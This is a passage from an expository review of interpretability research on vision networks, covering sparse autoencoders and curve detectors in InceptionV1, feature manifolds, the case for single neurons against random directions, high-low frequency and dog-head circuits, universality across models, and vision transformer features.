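In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons became pure features. Gorton tried a method of this kind on the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of a group of neurons at one image position and approximates them as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder computes each fᵢ from x with learned weights and a ReLU, so it is never negative. There are usually more directions than neurons. Training adjusts everything to minimise

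‖x − b − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the approximation error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total amount of feature activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to approximate each x with few features.

In the example with spaniels and terriers, a car gives the activations (10, 10). Two directions aligned with the neurons would need a total strength of 20 to represent it, while one direction halfway between them would need only 14.1. If cars are common enough in the data, the penalty therefore favours adding a car direction, although neither neuron is a car detector. But the autoencoder would also encode a spaniel and a terrier together as a car, because it receives only the two activations.

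Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each of the five early layers. The autoencoders had twice as many directions as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in 3a and 3b. In 3a she used only the 3×3 branch, and in 3b only the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are. She took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, sampling strongly active positions more often because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, hardly activate the network. Training used five billion activations in total.

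To interpret a feature, she used feature visualization and photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals of its activation range. She gives three examples of neurons that split into several features:

| Neuron | Description of the neuron | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1:44 | Not categorised in the 2020 overview | Brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast, edges |
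| 3b:376 | Object boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one for fur, at the same orientation |
| 3b:359 | Curves at two very different orientations | Two curve detectors, one for each orientation, and a double curve detector |

Neuron 3b:376 is the most awkward of these cases for someone who labels neurons. It had a reasonable description and did not look like a mixture of unrelated things, but the autoencoder found two features underlying it, one general and one specialized.

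### New curve features in the gaps

The ten curve neurons of 3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover, which *Curve Detectors* explained partly by double curve neurons that respond in the gaps. A double curve neuron fires for either of two orientations, so a later layer can distinguish them only with input from other neurons.

Gorton tested her features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as in the original experiments. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding strongly at orientations where no curve neuron does. No single neuron corresponds to these features. Their information is spread across neurons that respond mainly to other things, so studying the layer one neuron at a time will miss them.

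This supports the original claim that the layer covers all orientations, but corrects the idea that ten neurons do it. The match between features and known neurons is also reassuring, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, with no labels for which neurons were thought to detect curves.

The double curve neuron 3b:359 separated less cleanly, because one of the three features was again a double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed and trained two more with a higher penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

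We would expect this if the double curve feature were an artefact, but the penalty would favour the same result even if it were not. Suppose a left curve activates 3b:359 and a second neuron at 10 each, while a right curve activates 3b:359 and a third neuron. Describing the left curve with a double curve feature plus a correction from the second neuron gives a penalty of 20, while using a single left-curve feature gives 14.1. A stronger penalty therefore favours single curves whether or not the network treats the two orientations separately. The weights into 4a would be better evidence. If neurons in 4a combine 3b:359 with the second neuron to detect left curves, the network itself distinguishes the two orientations.

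Gorton describes her paper as a very early report. She thinks her examples are representative but doesn't try to prove it, and she leaves circuits built from the new features to future work.

### Curves as positions on a loop

Orientation is continuous, although a gap in orientation suggests a fixed set of curve detectors with some missing. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activations of the curve neurons change gradually and return to their starting values, so they trace a closed loop. Mathematicians call a smooth shape of this kind a manifold.

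A sparse autoencoder has to describe the loop with separate directions. Suppose two neighbouring curve neurons each have an activation of 17 for a curve halfway between their orientations. With one direction per neuron, the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the autoencoder's activations, is 34. Adding a direction halfway between them reduces the penalty to 24, even if that orientation has no special role in the network. A larger autoencoder can keep adding directions at ever finer intervals.

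The effect appears even in very simple data. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, which two numbers describe completely. The loss kept falling as the autoencoders covered the circle with dozens of features. The main concern in the paper is that an autoencoder might use its limited number of features to divide up common manifolds and miss rarer features altogether.

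Gorton's new curve features may therefore be real detectors that the neuron-by-neuron approach missed, or they may be extra points on a loop that any number of points could cover. Her tests with drawn curves can't distinguish these possibilities, because a feature would respond to curves in the gap either way.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues for the loop. Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the photographs for 3b:379, is a coauthor. The paper models a layer's activations as the sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. The curve manifold contributes a point only if a curve is present, and the curve's orientation determines where on the manifold that point lies.

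Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, still uses a sum of directions, but groups them into blocks. When a block is on, its directions can combine freely. In the simplest version, only the few blocks with the largest total strength stay on. The penalty for using many features therefore depends on the number of active blocks, and an image of a curve needs only one block, whatever the curve's orientation.

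The first test of block-sparse featurizers used artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The score was the share of each shape's variation that a single block recovered, with a best possible score of 0.99. Block-sparse featurizers scored 0.93 to 0.97, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53 because it broke each shape into pieces. The comparison favours the new method because the data were built to fit its assumptions, but it does show how badly an ordinary autoencoder can do when those assumptions are true.

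Fel and colleagues report that the curve neurons in InceptionV1 all read from a single continuous curve manifold. They also found additional Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times as the orientation θ goes through a full turn. The waves that repeat once, cos θ and sin θ, are enough to describe a flat circle. A neuron that responds to a narrow range of orientations also requires faster waves, because cos θ alone is positive for half of all orientations. The manifold is therefore a loop that bends through more than two dimensions.

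The loop is expected, because any family of neurons with overlapping responses, like those in the joint tuning curves, will trace one. The claim that the whole loop is the better unit of description is new and more debatable.

### Neurons, directions or loops

These results suggest that the neuron account may have been right but incomplete. On this reading, ten neurons detect curves, and some further curve features are spread over several neurons. Some of Gorton's features closely match the known neurons, which supports this. Goh and colleagues also found, in their experience with CLIP, that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, which would be odd if neurons were an arbitrary choice of unit.

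The other interpretation is that the neuron is the wrong unit even here. The layer would represent a curve's orientation as a continuous quantity, and the ten neurons would be points where it can be measured. The number ten, the gaps and the double curve neurons would then be accidents of training, not signs that some detectors are missing from a fixed set.

We can't use sparse autoencoders to decide between them, because their design already assumes an answer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that each of their features is a single direction, and that the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction but not a coherent treatment of the shape. The information need not be lost, though, if the features are studied together instead of separately. The same paper projected the activations onto the space spanned by the three features most closely tied to the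 days of the week, and recovered the continuous arrangement of the days.

The L1 penalty also distorts the estimated strengths of features. For one feature with true strength s, estimated strength f and a direction of length 1, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Every active feature is therefore underestimated by λ/2, and any feature with a strength below λ/2 disappears. Weak responses were the hardest part of the evidence on 3b:379 to interpret, so a method that removes them is a poor check on whether the neuron is pure.

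The neuron is clearly the wrong unit for describing the cars in 4d, because a description of each neuron would list dogs and leave cars as an unexplained extra. The choice of unit matters less for the curves in 3b. Curves still cause 3b:379 to fire, and its weights still show how, whether it is one of ten detectors or one reading from a loop. The choice does change the claim about the family, because a complete account of how the layer represents orientation has to include double curve neurons and others that nobody would list as curve detectors.

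To test the stronger version of the loop account, researchers could show the network a photograph of a curve and move the activations in 3b along the loop to an orientation in one of the gaps. If later layers use the loop, the circle detectors in 4a should respond as they do to a real curve at that orientation, and their response should change smoothly as the activations move through the gap.

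## What made these neurons tractable to study

Few neurons in InceptionV1 or CLIP have been explained as thoroughly as 3b:379. Several properties of curve detectors and multimodal neurons might account for how far the studies of them got. The two kinds of neuron share only some of these properties, so comparing them helps to show which properties matter, and for what.

| Possible reason | Curve detectors in 3b | Multimodal neurons in CLIP |
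|---|---|---|
| Few layers between neuron and pixels | Yes | No, dozens of layers |
| Test images that a short program can draw | Yes, from an orientation and a radius | No, except for images of words |
| Pre-activation linear in the previous layer | Yes, apart from the ReLU in the bottleneck | Yes, but the survey covered only the last convolutional layer |
| Symmetry within a family | Yes, approximate rotations | No |
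| A subject that people can see and name | Yes | Mostly, sometimes only with cultural knowledge |
| A feature common or useful enough for its own neuron | Apparently | Apparently, for a few people and many topics |
| A privileged basis | Yes | Yes |

### Depth and drawings

Being close to the pixels helped because anyone following the weights from the pixels to a neuron needs labels for every layer in between. The first layer's weights don't need such labels because they connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, which is why, as *Visualizing Weights* points out, researchers often show them as pictures.

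According to Olah's 2020 estimates, the team understood a much smaller share of neurons in later layers than in early vision. Of the 3,000 neurons they understood, about 845 were in early vision. The other 2,150 or so made up 24% of the roughly 8,900 later neurons. If the understood neurons were spread at random, only 6% of the connections in later layers would have one at both ends, compared with 64% in early vision. Depth alone does not make a circuit impossible to understand, though. The dog-head circuit lies deeper than the curve detectors and spans four layers, but Olah and colleagues could follow it because they recognised the parts of a head that feed into it.

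Naming what a neuron responds to can get easier in deeper layers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, that was trained on photographs of places. Human raters agreed on a description for 59% of the units in the first layer and 76% in the last. Their approval of descriptions written by other people rose from 82% to 91%, and their approval of the method's automatic labels rose from 37% to 71%. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add that people find texture detectors especially hard to label. The raters saw only the image patches that excited each unit most, so the figures measure little more than how easy the strongest responses are to name.

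Researchers could test curve detectors more precisely than CLIP's multimodal neurons because they could draw the curves themselves. An experimenter can change a curve's radius without changing its orientation, but cannot change how closely a photograph relates to Donald Trump without changing other things too. Written words are an exception, since a program can generate thousands of images of them. Dog-head detectors fall in between. Olah and colleagues suggest testing one with a three-dimensional model of a dog's head rendered from different angles, but they acknowledge that such tests take a lot of effort for abstract features.

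### Linearity, symmetry and names

Nearly every neuron in both networks, including the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55, has a pre-activation that is a weighted sum of earlier outputs. (In a ResNet, a shortcut adds the output of an earlier layer to the sum, which keeps it linear.) Linearity therefore can't explain why some neurons were easier to study than others. It only lets researchers use what they already know about the previous layer.

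Olah and colleagues expected the connections to be messy and were surprised to find orderly patterns, often with symmetry. Symmetry reduces the work, because an explanation of one curve detector largely covers the other nine. No rotation or other simple change turns CLIP's Trump neuron into its East Africa neuron, so researchers learn little about one from the 650 images labelled for the other. But even weights can be explained without symmetry. The car detector in 4c, which responds to windows above and wheels below, is understandable although it has no rotated copies.

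Researchers need a property they can state once they have found it, but it doesn't need to have a name already. For example, InceptionV1 has "high-low frequency detectors", which fire when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side only coarse patterns. This often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found these neurons confusing at first but simple in retrospect, and they say all seven of their arguments for curve detectors can be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. Neurons that respond to familiar subjects are still easier to notice, and this affects which neurons get studied.

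Usefulness is harder to assess because it is easy to reason in a circle, taking the existence of a Trump neuron as proof that he mattered to the training task. An independent test would count how often captions mention each of a thousand people and compare the counts with which people have neurons. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since layer 4c has a car neuron but the next layer spreads the car feature across dog detectors. The training task may also matter. Olah notes that some models trained to play Atari games seem mostly not to learn meaningful features, and he lists the reason as an open question.

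Researchers could describe what CLIP's neurons respond to, even though these neurons are far from the pixels, lack symmetry, and respond mostly to things no short program can draw. This suggests that describing a neuron's responses requires a subject people can recognise and a neuron largely devoted to it, while explaining its wiring also requires an understanding of the neurons that feed it. This inference rests on two cases, and nobody has tested it directly. The CLIP team also concentrated on responses, which may partly explain why an account of the wiring is missing. Olah and colleagues expected arguments from the weights to stay easy for high-level features, but the CLIP study did not test this.

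### Why a ReLU favours single neurons

A layer's activations define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature could lie along an axis or in any direction between the axes. A layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes the axes different from other directions.

A layer without a nonlinearity has no privileged basis. If W₁ is the matrix of weights into the layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, then for any rotation Q

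W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x

because Qᵀ undoes Q. A network with the rotated weights gives exactly the same outputs, and so has the same training loss, but each of its neurons measures a different direction. Its neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes. The vectors that CLIP compares at the end are like this, since rotating all the image and caption vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, make a similar point about vectors that represent words, whose single coordinates are unlikely to carry meaning.

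With a ReLU in the layer, the rotation no longer cancels, because in general

ReLU(Qz) ≠ Q · ReLU(z)

Suppose a layer has evidence of −5 for a curve, because the image contains an opposing curve, and evidence of 2 for a colour. The layer could give each feature its own neuron, or it could rotate the two features by 45 degrees, so that one neuron receives (curve + colour)/√2 and the other receives (colour − curve)/√2.

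| | Each feature on its own neuron | Features between the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | −5 and 2 | −2.1 and 4.9 |
| After the ReLU | 0 and 2 | 0 and 4.9 |
| Curve and colour, after undoing the rotation | 0 and 2 | −3.5 and 3.5 |

When a curve and a colour each have their own neuron, the ReLU removes negative evidence for the curve without changing the colour signal. If the neurons mix the two features instead, an opposing curve makes the colour look stronger than it is. A feature that needs its own cut-off, such as a curve, therefore works better on its own neuron, which is a reason to expect training to put it there.

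That reason can be weak. If the evidence is 2 for the curve and 5 for the colour, both pre-activations in the mixed arrangement are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can recover the features exactly. Under superposition, some features have to share neurons anyway. The argument also doesn't say what kind of feature will end up on a neuron, and it would apply equally to one that no person could describe. The privileged basis is a good reason to look at single neurons first, but 4e:55 has the same ReLU as 3b:379. (Language models contain spaces of both kinds, some with privileged axes and some without.)

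### Single neurons against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the axes are special by collecting the images that most excite a neuron and comparing them with images that score highest in a random direction. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, they compared the images with the highest values of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ and ⟨φ(x), v⟩

where v is a random direction and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum of the activations. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Each set of top images seemed to share some property, whether it came from a neuron or from a random direction. One neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, for example, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that a layer's neurons are no better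 than random directions for inspecting what the layer represents.

Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and found each unit's threshold, the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the area where the unit exceeds its threshold with the area that shows the concept:

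IoU = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then rotated the whole layer at random and measured again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the loss grew with the angle of rotation. A later layer could undo the rotation, so both versions contain the same information about the images. The difference must therefore come from how that information is aligned with the individual units.

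The two results can both be true, although the conclusions drawn from them conflict. Images with similar activations get similar scores along any direction, so the top images will often resemble each other even if the direction doesn't isolate anything. This is especially likely with handwritten digits, which come in only ten classes. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the similarity by eye, and they acknowledge that top images do not explain what happens on other inputs. The score that Bau and colleagues used falls when a unit fires outside the concept's area or misses part of it. It is the better test of whether a neuron detects something, and neurons score higher on it than random directions do.

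The test is still lenient, because a score of 0.04 requires an overlap of only about 8% when the unit's area and the concept's area are the same size. Bau and colleagues report, however, that changing the threshold did not affect how networks ranked. The test also depends on the list of concepts, which includes colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes but apparently nothing as simple as a curve. When the Circuits team compared such labels with their own for layer 3b, many units that looked like curve or boundary detectors were weakly matched to objects instead. Channel 372 matched "cat" best, but it seems to detect whiskers pointing left. The 80% drop is therefore better evidence about neurons like CLIP's, which respond to recognisable subjects, than about curve detectors.

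*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares the effects of removing neurons and removing rotated directions. Removing a neuron tended to affect the accuracy of particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction did. The effect on overall accuracy was only slightly larger for neurons. The neuron axes therefore seem special in how the network uses its activations, as well as in how people label them.

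### Months of work on ten neurons

The team expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. If the work took three months and every family has ten neurons, the same team would need 250 years to study all 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 this way. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the time went into methods that also work for other neurons, such as drawn stimuli and circuit editing. For CLIP, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the plots of the region, Trump and mental illness neurons, according to the contributions note in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. At 500 images per neuron, the whole layer of RN50x4 would need about 1.3 million labels.

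Studying a neuron closely takes so much work that researchers have to choose which ones to examine. Elhage and colleagues describe detailed accounts of a few neurons as a response to sceptics. One well-chosen example is enough to answer sceptics, but it is weak evidence about the typical neuron. Even within early vision, researchers spent months on some neurons and only a few minutes on many others.

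The random sample of 50 CLIP neurons partly guards against cherry-picking. It suggests that the neurons selected for the article's large chart of families are not rare exceptions, at least in having responses that people can describe. People also did about as well with random channels of InceptionV1 as with hand-picked ones, which supports the same conclusion. For the weights, the Circuits team let readers see the 50 strongest connections in each direction for any neuron in early vision, so readers can check for cherry-picking themselves. A random sample of circuits, graded like the 50 CLIP neurons, would be stronger evidence.

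### Untested intuitions and class-selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on striking examples and too little on hypotheses that could be proved wrong. A vivid image can give people a sense of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. They say that pictures of single neurons encourage people to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, and that the neuron is representative of the whole network.

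An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the first assumption can fail. If a neuron responds to random noise, optimization may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the single most probable image under the usual model of noise. Yet actual noise looks nothing like plain grey. With 10,000 pixels and a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, almost every noise image is at a distance of about 100 from the grey square.

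Their other cautionary example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still gave nearly the same map. The maps looked convincing largely because they picked out edges, which people expect to matter.

Their evidence about neurons concerns class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between classes of images. In earlier experiments, switching off highly selective neurons did no more harm than switching off others, though one study that removed several at a time found a mild benefit from selectivity. Removing a neuron can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place, since training had already adapted the rest of the network to its presence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020),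 in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself, adding a term to the loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity:

| Network and images | Change in class selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced almost to zero | Fell by about 2% |
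| All models and datasets tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

These results are evidence against the assumption that the neurons with the clearest class preferences matter most. They are much weaker evidence against the importance of curve detectors. A neuron that responds to curves in clocks, wheels, cups and dogs may have very low class selectivity, so a network could have almost no class-selective neurons and still have many curve detectors. The objection is more serious for CLIP's neurons, which respond to subjects that resemble classes. But even if some networks can do without such neurons, CLIP may still rely on them.

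Olah and colleagues had already replied to the charge that such claims can't be falsified. They propose studying networks as a natural science studies organisms, by making experimentally refutable claims about small circuits, and they accept that these claims cover much less than the whole network's behaviour. The hand-set curve detectors are the best example, since they might have failed to reproduce the learned responses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) partly supports this reply. It finds that causal and mechanistic work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other approaches do, but rates the hypotheses in that work as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure.

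Leavitt and Morcos suggest a hypothesis that would meet a higher standard, using curves as their example. If single curve neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network relies more on curve features represented as directions across neurons, removing those directions should do more damage. None of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors is a test of this kind. Gorton's features now provide some of the directions such a test needs. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of activity in both cases, because a larger intervention might do more damage simply by being larger.

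## Whether the results hold for other neurons and other vision models

The months of work on ten curve detectors would be more worthwhile if other networks contained the same neurons, because researchers could then reuse the explanation. The methods also need to work on other neurons, but the team may have succeeded with curve detectors partly because people expected vision networks to detect curves, so the team already knew what to look for.

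### Detectors for a change in texture

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a type of neuron that nobody expected, which responds to fine detail on one side of its window and coarse patterns on the other. The paper identifies fifteen of them in 3a, the layer before the one containing the best-studied curve detectors. The photographs that most strongly activate one of them, 3a:136, include a microphone's metal mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers. But the neuron also fires for the text of a watermark, and for a music player where brushed metal meets a shiny screen. "Boundary detector" would be the wrong label because these neurons can fire without an object boundary.

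The team drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

The weights explain where the orientation comes from. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 belong to one of two groups, and the same two groups feed every detector in the family. The team separated them by approximating each detector's weights as

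W(u, v, i) ≈ S₁(u, v) · h(i) + S₂(u, v) · l(i)

Here h(i) and l(i), which are never negative, measure how strongly input neuron i belongs to each group. All the detectors share the same h and l, but each has its own maps S₁ and S₂, which show where each group excites or inhibits it. In tests with drawn patterns, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two maps are close to opposites, so fine detail inhibits the detector where coarse patterns excite it.

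Suppose a detector has a weight of +1 for fine detail on the left and coarse patterns on the right, and −1 for coarse patterns on the left and fine detail on the right. Fine detail on the left and coarse patterns on the right, each at a strength of 5, give a sum of 10. Swapping the sides gives −10, and fine detail on both sides gives 5 − 5 = 0. The detector therefore gets its orientation from how it arranges inputs that have no orientation themselves, whereas curve detectors combine lines and small curves that are already oriented.

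InceptionV1's bottleneck may have made the two groups look tidier, because it also compresses the inputs into a few channels. However, the team found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck. One input neuron, conv2d2:181, fits imperfectly. It detects texture contrast and has its own spatial structure, but judging by the weights, it mostly serves as a detector of fine detail.

In 3b, the detectors mainly help to find object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons there with the largest overall weights from the family, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, responds to a change in texture in either direction. This makes sense if its role is to detect that an object ends, regardless of which side is in focus.

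The neurons' behaviour and weights agree, which shows that these methods can also work for unintuitive features. The evidence is still less complete than for curve detectors. Schubert and colleagues did not label photographs across a neuron's whole range of activation or build a copy of a neuron with hand-set weights, so they are less able to rule out a weak second function.

### Dog heads facing left and right

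The neurons that detect dog heads are in much later layers of InceptionV1 than the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the network first processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and that later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could have detected a head by looking for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the window.

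A simplified version shows what the inhibition adds. Let l and r be the evidence for a head facing left and right:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

either = left + right

| Image | l | r | Simple sum, l + r | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Head facing right | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Jumbled parts of a head | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

A neuron that only added up the evidence would respond the same way to a head and to a jumble of head parts. The real circuit is less strict, because parts of a head can also influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways.

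The positions of the weights fit this account too. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it should be. Where the pathways meet, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, which brings the snout to the same point whichever way the dog faces.

Olah and colleagues planned to test the account by editing the weights, but the Circuits thread contains no later article on dog heads. Olah's slides describe removing a detector for right-facing heads. This showed that the pathway matters, but not that the mutual inhibition works as proposed. One could test the inhibition by removing the inhibitory weights and checking whether the later neurons start to fire for jumbled heads.

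There is thus less evidence for neurons in deeper layers. The team rebuilt the curve detectors by hand and tested the high-low frequency detectors with drawings, but the account of the dog-head detectors rests mostly on reading the weights. For the car detector in layer 4c, the only published evidence is a short description of its weights.

### Similar neurons in other convolutional networks

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when they learn different tasks. Researchers widely accept it for the first layer, where networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues argue that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising if those features recurred across networks and connected in the same ways.

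The claim affects what kind of research is worth doing. If it is true, researchers could build a catalogue of visual features that applies to many models. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope these do not change every year.

Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. But neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dogs, can also be correlated. Olah and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, in which researchers establish what several neurons detect, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that similar weights connect those features.

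"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its evidence that the same features form in different models as anecdotal. The researchers found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. The paper also reports that a couple of low-level features recur in plain convolutional networks the researchers trained themselves, and in models trained on photographs of places.

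The evidence for high-low frequency detectors goes further. Schubert and colleagues found them as single neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also analysed the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and found the same two groups of inputs arranged in opposite patterns. This meets part of the standard for a shared circuit. But they report only candidates for three directions in an AlexNet trained on places.

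The team planned to follow its articles on the behaviour and circuits of curve detectors with one comparing models. The thread contains the first two articles but not the comparison. As a result, there is less published evidence that convolutional networks share a circuit for curve detectors, the most thoroughly studied neurons, than for high-low frequency detectors.

These examples also don't show how common such matches are, because the researchers started with features they already knew and looked for the closest counterparts elsewhere. They could have found every one of these examples even if few neurons in InceptionV1 had counterparts in the other networks. To estimate how common matches are, they could instead draw 100 neurons at random from InceptionV1 and count how many have a counterpart in each of the other networks.

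### Learned features in vision transformers

Vision Transformers are a harder test of universality, because their attention layers don't apply a fixed grid of weights at every position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examines three: one trained on labelled images, a CLIP model, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images.

This study examined features rather than single neurons. Each feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder learned from the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to for each token. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total.

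They also compared features with raw neurons by rating 640 pictures per layer without knowing whether each showed a feature or a neuron. Sixteen people from outside the field made similar judgements, and both groups found features easier to interpret in every layer. If the neurons in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, as the rest of the method suggests, we would expect this result. No ReLU acts on each of those coordinates separately, so we have less reason to expect them to be individually interpretable than InceptionV1's neurons.

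Features in early layers respond to things like colours and lines, and many in later layers respond to objects. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some represent the narrow space between two objects, for example, or a vanishing point.

Several features in the second layer respond to curves at particular angles, and together they cover the full circle. The study also traced how a feature in a later layer comes to detect the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts contribute to a line detector, which contributes to a simpler curve detector, and both detectors contribute to the final one. The order is much the same as in InceptionV1, despite the different architecture. This supports the universality of curve features, but it doesn't show that each curve has its own neuron in a transformer.

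Other features depend on the transformer's design. A corner detector in the first layer fires if the corner fits within one patch, but not if it spans several. Position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches. They use the location information that the model adds to each patch, and together they cover the whole image.

### Why attention makes circuits large

In a convolutional network, the same 5×5 grid of weights connects two neurons at every position and in every image. An attention layer instead computes from each image how much information to move from one patch to another. With 196 patches, one attention head has 196 × 196 = 38,416 possible connections.

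The transformer study avoids most of this complexity by averaging each feature over all tokens and following its effects from layer to layer in the residual stream. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

where u₀ is the typical (median) activation of u. The quantity m can be the score of a class or the activation of another feature. The first factor estimates how much d affects m, and the other two estimate how much u changes d. To find a circuit, the researchers start from the last layer and repeatedly keep the features with the most important connections to those already chosen.

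They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score for the target class that a circuit reproduces, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit made from | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

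A circuit can have good faithfulness even if its connections are wrong. When the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its later features fell by only about 54% on average, so much of that activity seems to come from outside the circuit.

In one experiment, researchers edited the model to remove misleading features for seven classes. The circuit for freight cars, for example, included a feature for graffiti, which often appears in photographs of them. After the edit, a score for telling the real object from pictures with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed. Compared with the resemblance between curve circuits, this is better evidence that these particular features matter.

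However, averaging over tokens removes information about position. In InceptionV1, the weights show that small curves excite a larger curve detector at the right places along its arc. The transformer's curve circuit shows which features contribute but not how their positions fit together. The method also leaves out what the attention and MLP layers do, a limitation stated in the study.

### Whether larger models have clearer neurons

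Larger models might have clearer neurons because they can give more features a neuron of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine models that ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images with captions.

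The researchers used the same task as Borowski and colleagues, in which people use reference images to pick which of two new images excites a unit more. They chose 84 units at random from each model for the main comparison, and about 30 people judged each unit. Across all conditions, they collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

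With natural images as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Model size, training data and architecture made no practically relevant difference, and the newer ConvNeXt and Vision Transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Natural images helped more than optimised ones for every model tested with both, including a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes.

The 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. For two ResNet-50 models, one of them a CLIP model, the researchers also ran the task with less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activations and the matching percentile at the weak end. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with optimised ones. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in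 this harder version.

A layer's depth made little consistent difference to how easy its units were to interpret, except in the two CLIP models, where later layers were clearly easier. This is encouraging for the multimodal neurons at the end of CLIP's vision model, but the task cannot show whether a unit responds to the same subject across photographs, drawings and words.

The results don't conflict with those for transformer features, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested individual units and not learned directions.

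### An automated test of 835 models

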